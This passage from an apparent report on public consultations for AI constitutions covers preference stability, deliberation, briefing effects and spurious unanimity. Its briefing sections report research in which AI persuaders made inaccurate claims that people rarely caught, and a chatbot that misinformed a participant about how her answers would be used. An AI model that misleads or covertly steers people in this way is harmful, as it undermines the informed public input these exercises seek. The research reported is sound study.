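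*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-informed people can also lack a settled view on a question they have never considered. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements of its answers.) The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone constructing a preference may think of victims on Monday and of false accusations on Thursday, and have a real reason for her answer each time. If she would agree three times out of four, she has a weak preference, and researchers would need to ask her several times to detect it.

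### Correcting for chance

Test-retest stability is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Some answers match by luck, especially when nearly everyone gives the same one. Cohen's kappa, a statistic more often used to compare two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if people's second answers had nothing to do with their first. Kappa is 1 for perfect stability and 0 for what chance alone would produce. In this invented example, 100 people vote twice on two statements:

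| | Divisive statement | Popular statement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree both times | 45 | 85 |
| Disagree both times | 45 | 5 |
| Change from agree to disagree | 5 | 5 |
| Change from disagree to agree | 5 | 5 |
| Matching answers | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For the popular statement, 90 per cent agree each time, so chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent matching answers. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. It is low because half of the ten people who rejected the statement the first time accepted it the second time. The vote reliably shows how popular the statement is but not who opposes it, which matters for a method like Polis that groups people by how they vote. A public constitution consists mostly of popular statements, so organisers should publish the raw agreement as well as kappa.

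Perfectly stable answers aren't always desirable. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long period of practice. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts, on a scale similar to kappa. The paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any improvement in their skill.

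### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked Americans recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. OpenAI helped to fund the research, which consisted of two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session presented 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to notice. They analysed only people who had given at least half of the requested answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

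The second study had three easy recurring pairs, on which more than 99 per cent of choices favoured the same patient, and three hard ones. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited three years and had no elderly dependents. The patients also differed in weight. Participants chose the first patient 52.9 per cent of the time.

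Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to a recurring pair that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent. Average stability was at least 99 per cent for the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent for the hard ones. In the first study, only one pair really divided participants, and its stability was 90 per cent. In the second, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer on at least one recurring pair.

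This measure gives higher figures than test-retest agreement. Someone who chooses the same patient in eight sessions out of ten is 80 per cent stable, but two of her ten answers picked at random match only 64 per cent of the time. Given how much participants varied, two answers from the same person to the same hard question would match roughly 80 per cent of the time.

Close choices seem to explain the reversals better than haste does. On the pair described above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, then calculated how far apart the two patients were for that person. The closer the patients were, the more often the person switched (the correlation between distance and stability was 0.43 for the hard pairs). Boerstler and colleagues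 accept that some people who switched may have been indifferent, in which case either choice was consistent with their values.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, models of two sessions by the same person made the same prediction for 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of two different people did so for 73.4 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because each session's model was fitted to about 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all their sessions. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, session models agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time, so imprecise modelling probably accounts for much of the apparent inconsistency between a person's sessions.

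The samples were small, and nobody's choice affected a real patient. People who stayed for most of the ten sessions may have been more careful than average. Still, the contrast between easy and hard pairs probably applies to AI principles. "The AI should be fair" is like an easy pair, since almost everyone accepts it. People are more likely to change their answers when a principle forces them to choose between two things they value, such as privacy and preventing crime.

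### People who judge AI answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between an answer that used a chatbot's memories of them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. Random answers would match at most about half the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is at least about 0.36. Participants preferred the same answer again 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With only ten people, these rates could easily be off by ten points either way, but because of the difference, the researchers tested their model only on strong preferences.

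Judgements that depend less on taste may be more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in two existing collections of human ratings, both on 100-point scales. One, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbots' answers. When the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. The researchers classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as non-attitudes.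 They had picked these 44 for being inconsistent, so the proportion can't be generalised to all ratings.

The other collection, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. The researchers found three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Inattention may explain some of this, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

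They also report that more consistent raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. A simpler explanation may be that someone who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters would favour people who find most things harmful.

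*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty people chose between AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice in 91 per cent of these cases, and some praised the answer they had just turned down. Nobody chose again, so the experiment didn't test stability, and people may just have forgotten two similar texts. Still, the result is a reason for caution about written explanations, which OpenAI used in its survey to infer rules from rankings.

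### Do opinions formed in deliberation last?

Even if a weekend of discussion gives people firmer opinions, those opinions may not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up to America in One Room, a deliberative poll for which 523 registered voters met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same surveys.

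The researchers averaged each person's views on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores changed considerably over the weekend, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Ten months later, participants had largely returned to their earlier positions. The remaining differences appeared to vanish when compared with changes in the control group.

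Fishkin and colleagues argue that participants' return towards their earlier opinions doesn't undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and they go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable defence of advice on a single decision. It is less convincing for a constitution that will guide a model for a year or more, because it matters why opinions reverted. If participants forgot the facts, their opinions at the end of the weekend were better informed. If they had been carried along by the discussion and later reconsidered, their later opinions deserve more weight. In this case, a pandemic and a bitter election campaign had also given them new things to consider.

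The weekend did have other lasting effects. A year later, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, and Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation had made them more politically engaged. A briefing on AI might leave people more interested in the subject without settling their views on a particular rule.

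### What unstable answers do to a constitution

Anthropic's exercise scored each statement by multiplying the shares of agreement in two opinion groups, and the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. If 87 per cent of each group really support a statement, it should score 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.757, which is enough. But if a random tenth of the answers flip because people are unsure or misread the statement, agreement in each group falls to 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.1, or 79.6 per cent, and the score falls to 0.634, well below the cut-off. Even 3 flips in every 100 answers would exclude the statement.

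Random flips lower a popular statement's score because they turn more agreements into disagreements than the reverse. If answers to every statement flipped equally often, the order would hardly change. Because Anthropic's team set the cut-off to get a fixed number of ideas, they would have ended up with much the same list and a lower cut-off. But answers to confusing statements can flip more often. If 92 per cent of each group support a confusing statement and a tenth of the answers flip, it scores 0.70. A clear statement with 87 per cent support and 2 per cent of answers flipped scores 0.73, so it gets in ahead of the confusing one despite having less support.

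People with no opinion can raise a statement's score if they click "Agree" whenever something sounds good. Suppose that 40 per cent of participants do this and that 78 per cent of the rest support the statement. The recorded agreement would be about 87 per cent. Asking the same question twice wouldn't expose the problem, because these participants would click "Agree" both times and their answers would look stable.

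Instability may be harder to notice when a developer trains a scoring model directly on people's choices. Wu trained two such models after reversing some of the choices at random. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But reversing about 16 per cent halved the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers (33 per cent for the larger model). Reversing the closest 30 per cent of choices did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent. Boerstler's participants also wavered most on close choices. However, Wu reversed all of the closest choices, whereas people who answered them at random would get only about half wrong.

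### Which AI exercises asked twice

Several public exercises on AI asked people the same question twice, but usually with something in between that was meant to influence them. The deliberative polls and the Belgian panel surveyed participants before and after the event. Collective Dialogues and Chain of Alignment asked for overall support before and after people had gone through the individual items. A changed answer could therefore reflect learning, instability or both.

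The control group for Meta's 2023 forum came closest to a test of stability, because its members answered both surveys without attending the forum. But the published results don't show how many of them changed their answers. Researchers with access to the individual answers could easily calculate how stable the answers to each question were.

Hitzig and colleagues explain that returning participants in the CoVal survey ranked new sets of answers, so the survey did not directly measure whether their preferences were stable. Each set already included one answer from the original survey. The researchers could easily have added a second and checked whether people still preferred the same one of the two.

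### A feasible test

An exercise like Anthropic's could measure stability without becoming much longer. During the vote, organisers could repeat three or four of about 40 statements, well after they first appear. This would mainly catch careless answers, since people might remember what they said a few minutes earlier.

A second wave some weeks later would better test whether views are settled. Organisers could limit it to the 40 statements closest to the cut-off. Each participant in Anthropic's exercise voted on about one statement in seven, so a returning participant would have only five or six votes to repeat. If 685 people came back, as in the CoVal survey, each statement would get about 95 repeated answers, enough to estimate its stability to within about six percentage points. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences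 repeatedly over time. But only 29 of the 82 people recruited for Boerstler's second study gave all the requested answers.

Organisers could measure the effect of wording by showing some people a reversed version of a statement. Someone who agrees both that a chatbot should remember past conversations and that it should forget them is probably agreeing out of habit. When people compare two answers, organisers could swap the answers' positions on the screen to see whether people tend to choose the one on the left.

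Organisers need two more comparisons to detect the effects of learning and outside events. They could brief a randomly chosen half of the returning participants before they vote again, and use the other half as a control group. They could also ask a few hundred new people the same questions during the second wave. If their answers differ clearly from those in the first wave, a new product or a scandal may have changed public opinion.

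When people change their answers mostly in one direction, it suggests that their standards have shifted, while random wavering should produce roughly balanced changes. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrasing in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One kept 61 of their labels and the other kept 67. One annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which is consistent with random wavering.

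Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. In a public exercise, this could silence people who are new to the subject, much as a screening test does. It would be safer for organisers to rewrite any statement whose support depends on its wording, then put it to another vote. If people understand a statement and still waver, they may see good reasons on both sides, and a group with more time could discuss when each set of reasons should prevail.

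## How organisers and experts shape the answers

If support for a statement depends on its wording, whoever writes it has some control over the result. Organisers make many such choices, and participants who know little about AI have few facts of their own to check them against.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Anthropic asked which rules a chatbot should follow, not whether to build one |
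| The first examples | Anthropic's vote opened with 21 seed statements |
| The briefing | The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications |
| The experts | The Collective Dialogues team found its experts through personal contacts |
| Moderation | The Collective Intelligence Project cut 1,127 statements to 275 |
| The summary | GPT-4 turned answers from the Collective Dialogues participants into draft policy clauses |

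Researchers have tested the effects of briefings much more thoroughly than those of seed statements, moderation or summaries.

### Benefits, risks and who presents them

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or nothing. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The text about benefits raised the average by 20.5 points and the text about harms lowered it by 29.4, so the two groups that read a text differed by about a quarter of the scale.

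Most opinions on policy moved less. On a scale of the same length, the text about costs raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The text about benefits lowered that support by 4.2 points, which could be due to chance, but raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because the text was about saving energy in buildings. People who read either text also considered themselves slightly less informed about the subject than people who read nothing.

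Another experiment found that policy views were hard to change. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast. ScienceBlog reports that the forecasts made people expect automation a little sooner but barely changed their support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* notes that the study did not test whether people found the forecasts credible.

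Emphasising one risk doesn't necessarily distract people from others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and UK. Five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival raised belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

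The choice of which risk to describe still matters. In survey experiments with Chinese internet users, *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* found that acceptance of generative AI fell most when the risk was losing personal property, and least when it was a technical or ethical conflict. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. The second study aimed to improve campaigns, but organisers also choose which risk to emphasise, perhaps without noticing, whenever they pick an example for a briefing.

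Brodeur and colleagues gave no participant both texts, so their experiment can't show what a balanced briefing would do. If the two effects added up, someone who read both would be about 9 points more negative than someone who read neither. The text about costs covered AI more generally, so the two were not an exact match. Even so, giving each side the same number of words doesn't guarantee a neutral briefing.

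Who presents the information seems to matter less than its content. When Brodeur and colleagues attributed the positive text to a scientist, it raised the rating by 20.4 points, compared with 20.7 for a journalist. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans the same message about a policy and either told them it came from a human policy expert, told them it came from an expert AI model, or gave no source. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive. Neither experiment tested the effect of telling people that most experts agree, which might well be more persuasive than a single expert's name. But they suggest that organisers can't rely on participants to discount a slanted text just because they know who wrote it.

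### Seed statements, moderation and summaries

The evidence on seed statements is much weaker. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, a survey experiment on another subject, found effects large enough to matter for policy. It suggests that campaigners could make their proposal look more moderate by contrasting it with an extreme one. A seed statement could have a similar effect. After voting on "The AI should report every crime", people might find "The AI should report threats of violence" more reasonable than they otherwise would.

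In the Polis example in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024), participants read that statements are displayed in random order. Random order stops one sequence from influencing everyone in the same way, but the organisers' seed statements still affect which topics people see. Anthropic's pilots without seeds drew off-topic statements, which suggests that seeds did influence contributions, although the pilots also differed from the main vote in whom they admitted. A proper test would randomly divide participants between two separate Polis conversations with different seeds, then compare the new statements and the principles that won. If privacy came up often only where a seed had mentioned it, the organisers would be partly responsible for its place in the constitution.

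Moderation and summaries are harder for participants to check. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a thorough analysis of one such dialogue typically takes dozens of hours and requires some knowledge of statistics. Organisers could have two teams independently moderate and summarise the same contributions, then publish the differences. This would roughly double the work but show how much the result depends on the team.

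### AI systems as mediators

Language models can do some of this work at much lower cost. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with a small group as follows:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
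3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose one.
4. Participants criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated them higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. Views within a group also tended to move closer together. The results held up in an online assembly that reflected the British population.

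These results show that people found the statements acceptable, but they don't show whether the statements were well informed. The system works from what participants write and does not check it for accuracy. If everyone in a group believes that a chatbot learns from each conversation, the mediator may produce a clear and popular statement based on that mistake. A participant could also try to influence the mediator with false evidence. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists invented claims of overwhelming public and expert support as one way to do this.

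### AI systems as briefers

An AI briefer could answer questions that a fixed booklet leaves open and adapt its explanations to each person, but it could also move opinions a long way. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

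In the first two studies, the AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. In the first, they raised it by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. They later outperformed 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The largest effect of Meta's weekend-long 2023 forum was equivalent to 11.5 points on this scale, although the forum covered different subjects and its briefing was not meant to persuade.

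Much of the AI systems' advantage came from the amount of information they supplied. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

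Participants were poor at recognising false claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more). This is worrying for public exercises on AI, where most participants know little about the subject.

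In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked many of the participants again. Among these people, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But organisers usually hold the vote right after a briefing, when its influence is greatest, and a developer might use the result for longer than that influence lasts.

These AI systems were instructed to persuade. A briefer instructed to explain both sides would presumably have a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction, but participants couldn't easily tell if the briefer was slightly biased. Limiting its replies to human speed and length would only partly help, since the limited system was still as persuasive as the best debaters.

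### When the company explains its own model

An AI company knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, how the model is trained and how people use it. It also has an interest in which rules the public supports. Its explainer for participants could be accurate and still leave out something important, such as how often a safety filter blocks harmless requests. Outside reviewers can correct false statements but may not know what is missing.

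A demonstration can also influence people without making any argument. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, in which using generative AI made attitudes towards it more positive. Trying a chatbot is probably one of the best ways to learn what it does, so organisers shouldn't avoid demonstrations. But they could include tasks on which the chatbot fails as well as ones on which it succeeds, and tell people to expect mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which such warnings reduced the bias people acquired from AI.

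The conflict of interest is greatest when the company's own model gives the briefing. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company might do this unintentionally, because it has already trained the model to follow the rules under discussion. A chatbot trained to refuse medical questions may explain the case for refusing better than the case against. Chatbots can also get facts wrong. In the Democratic Fine-Tuning interviews, the chatbot misinformed a participant about how her answers would be used.

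Organisers could randomly assign participants to AI briefers built on different companies' models and given the same instructions. If support for a principle depended on the briefer, organisers would know that at least one briefer was skewing the answers. This comparison would miss any bias the models shared, so at least one group should get a text written by people.

### Influence or legitimacy?

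Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that make an organisation look accountable without giving participants real influence. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023, before the companies' main public exercises. They found that public participation at these companies gave people no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. One employee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

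Groves and colleagues conclude that participation washing may be occurring, but they don't conclude that companies run participation mainly to gain legitimacy. They found that the profit motive discouraged participation more than it encouraged it. Public participation costs money, and one interviewee thought five years of bad headlines had not affected the company's share price or revenue. The sample was small and mostly people already interested in the subject, so it can't show how common any of this was.

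Organisers also defend participation on broader grounds. In their essay on deliberative technology, Konya and colleagues argue that powerful institutions will shape the future in any case, and that people can keep control of it only if those institutions learn what the public wants and act on it. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project have also said openly that their exercises are only advisory. This openness is a good answer to a charge of deception, but not to the complaint that participants have little influence.

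The exercises since then have had some influence on training at Anthropic and the wording of rules at OpenAI. But OpenAI did not adopt the larger changes that many participants wanted, and Meta has not named any change that resulted from its forums. A company could make the charge easier to test by announcing before a vote which rules the result could change and how much support a change would need.

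### Safeguards

An advisory group can check a briefing before participants see it, as reviewers from outside the companies did for Stanford's 2025 forum. The group is most useful if its members disagree, because a critic of the company is more likely to notice what the company has left out. But if every member has to approve every sentence, the group may drop disputed points, which could include the most important facts. It would be better to print both versions of a disputed point and explain why they differ.

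Publishing the materials lets outsiders look for errors, though usually too late to help the participants. Publication works much better for a booklet than for an AI briefer. At 37 factual claims per conversation, 1,000 participants would hear about 37,000 claims, and no two people would hear quite the same ones. Organisers would have to publish the model's name and version, its instructions and, with participants' consent, the conversations, then check a random sample.

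Random assignment is the strongest of these safeguards because it measures a briefing's influence directly. The company could write one version and its critics another, and each would go to half of the participants. With 500 people in each half and support of around 80 per cent, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If support for a principle was similar under both versions, the choice of briefing probably didn't decide the result. If it differed by 20 points, the organisers should publish both figures instead of the average.

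It would also help to include a placebo group that does the same activity without the relevant content. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a 1,007-person experiment on support for science funding, included such a group. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a scenario about the effects of funding cuts, while the placebo group did a similar writing task unrelated to policy. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the message from the effect of spending time with a friendly AI system.

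Moderators or software may also misrepresent what people meant, and showing participants the result protects against this. The Habermas Machine does so by having participants criticise each draft. Participants can say whether a statement expresses their opinion, but not necessarily whether it rests on a false belief. Organisers should also show them which statements moderators removed and why, because people who see only the final text can't tell whether something they cared about is missing.

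## What agreement on a principle shows when people disagree about facts

Participants who understand a principle and have a settled view of it may still approve it for incompatible reasons. Chain of Alignment points out that support depends on both what a person values and what they expect to happen, and a vote records only the combined result.

Suppose two groups vote on the principle "the AI should state how confident it is" (the groups and figures are invented). Chatbot users want to know which answers to trust, so each gains 1 if the stated confidence is accurate and loses 1 if it isn't. These payoffs are reversed for professional advisers, who compete with the chatbot, because disappointed users come back to them.

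The users think there is a 90 per cent chance that the stated confidence will be accurate, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or +0.8. The advisers think there is a 90 per cent chance that it will be inaccurate, so each of them also expects +0.8. Everyone votes for the principle, and its group-aware consensus score on Polis would be close to the maximum of 1.

If both groups held the same belief, they would disagree about the principle:

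| Shared belief that the confidence will be accurate | Users expect | Advisers expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.8 | −0.8 |

If the shared belief is *q*, users expect 2*q* − 1 and advisers expect 1 − 2*q*. Unless *q* is 50 per cent, one group wants the principle and the other opposes it. Their agreement is an example of spurious unanimity, in which people with opposed values agree on a choice only because they also hold opposed factual beliefs. One of the groups will regret its vote whether or not the stated confidence is accurate.

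### Mongin's argument

The term comes from the French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, he criticises the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics. According to this principle, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, whoever judges on society's behalf should prefer it too.

Mongin replies that a policymaker needs reasons for a judgement, and that people's preference for something isn't a reason by itself. They may just have a taste for it, or may have overlooked some of its effects. The policymaker therefore has to look at people's reasons. If these contradict each other, the policymaker can't accept them all, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. The policymaker may still support the option, but only by accepting one side's reasons, and the agreement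 adds no further support.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Neither group is irrational or confused, but Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

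Mongin also applies the term to cases in which everyone knows the facts. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect and dislike the second, sentimentalists feel the reverse, and both groups support the bridge on balance. Mongin argues that this agreement should not count either. That seems too strict, because political coalitions often work this way and neither group will find that it misjudged the outcome. His argument is much more convincing when the groups disagree about the facts, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

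Mongin also distinguishes preferences from votes. A unanimous vote may have authority because citizens are entitled to decide, whatever their reasons. He suspects, without developing the point, that spurious unanimity is a problem for democratic decisions too, though not one that calls democracy itself into question. Most public exercises on AI have been advisory, so participants weren't exercising a right to decide. Their votes were mainly useful as evidence of what people want, and spurious unanimity weakens that evidence.

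People can also agree on a procedure for incompatible reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Similarly, participants might approve of letting the public write an AI's rules because each expects to be in the majority.

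It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Mongin shows that when two people have different beliefs and opposed preferences between two outcomes, there are infinitely many possible choices on which they would agree for opposite reasons. But these are choices a theorist can construct, not principles people have proposed for a chatbot. The high consensus in Anthropic's public constitution may come more from vague wording than from opposed beliefs. We can't tell from the votes, because nobody asked participants what they expected each principle to do.

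### When agreement still counts

Some economists have tried to save the Pareto principle by narrowing it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. A man who thinks his chance of winning is *p* expects *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above five in six. Both can't have such good odds, so their agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel. (There may be other reasons to allow it.)

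Gilboa and colleagues would count unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of individual values, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs. With equal weights and equal numbers of users and advisers, the gains and losses in the chatbot example cancel out, so the principle is worth 0 to society even though every voter expects +0.8.

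Agreement on probabilities can be misleading too, as Mongin shows with an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones. Suppose that 10 per cent are white. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep the result to themselves. Each then estimates the chance that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball estimates 10 per cent, because the total is even only if the other person has drawn one as well. If both say 10 per cent, the average of their estimates is also 10 per cent, but both must have drawn white balls, so the total is certainly even. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call agreement that depends on people holding different private information "complementary ignorance". In Mongin's example the problem disappears once the two people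 hear each other's estimates, which is an argument for letting participants talk before they vote.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less demanding test. It allows people to disagree about the facts, but requires at least one belief that would lead all of them to support the option if they shared it. The chatbot example fails this test because no single belief would make both users and advisers expect to gain.

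Suppose the second group were doctors instead of advisers. Doctors gain 2 if the stated confidence is accurate, because patients bring them the doubtful cases, and lose 0.5 if it isn't. They think accuracy is only 40 per cent likely, but they still expect a gain of 0.5 (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5). Users and doctors disagree considerably about the facts, but their agreement passes the test because both would approve under any shared belief above 50 per cent. Organisers could run this test without asking what anyone believes, since they would only need to know how good or bad each outcome would be for each group.

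A stricter version would require everyone to gain under every participant's belief. The users and doctors would not meet it, because the users' expected gain would be −0.2 under the doctors' estimate of 40 per cent.

A principle can pass the 2013 test and still not work. If the true chance of accuracy were 5 per cent, users and doctors would all be worse off, even though their agreement wasn't spurious. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. This would exclude known errors, such as the belief that a chatbot learns from every conversation, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are reasonable.

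Giving everyone the same briefing may not prevent spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that it can arise even among people with the same set of possible beliefs. For example, an honest briefing might report that experts' estimates of accuracy range from 10 to 90 per cent. Users and advisers could both accept this range, with users leaning towards the top and advisers towards the bottom.

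Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. He proves that a planner who follows every unanimous preference must give some people no weight, unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible. This holds even if people's views are very similar. Organisers therefore can't promise both to follow every unanimous preference and to give everyone some weight.

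### Estimating what informed people would choose

Political scientists have tried to estimate how people would vote if they knew more, and they call the results "enlightened preferences". *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a demanding version of this ideal from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who defines interests as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn from living through the consequences of each choice.

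In practice, researchers use a survey that records people's opinions, background and score on a knowledge quiz. They fit a model such as

P(agree) = *F*(*a* + *bx* + *ck* + *dxk*)

where *x* stands for characteristics such as age or income, *k* is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *F* turns the total into a probability. The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently. The researchers then set *k* to 1 for everyone, leave the other characteristics unchanged, and average the predictions.

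For example, 1,000 people might vote as follows on "the AI should report illegal activity" (the figures are invented):

| | Low quiz score | High quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 people, 80% agree | 100 people, 40% agree |
| 40 and over | 200 people, 70% agree | 300 people, 60% agree |

Overall support is 68 per cent. Among high scorers it is 55 per cent, but most of them are 40 or over. If everyone answered like the high scorers in their own age group, support would be 50 per cent.

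In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels applied this approach to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He tested the claims that uninformed voters use cues and shortcuts to vote as if they were informed, and that their errors cancel out across a large electorate. The evidence supported neither claim. People's estimated chances of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from what they would have been if those people were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

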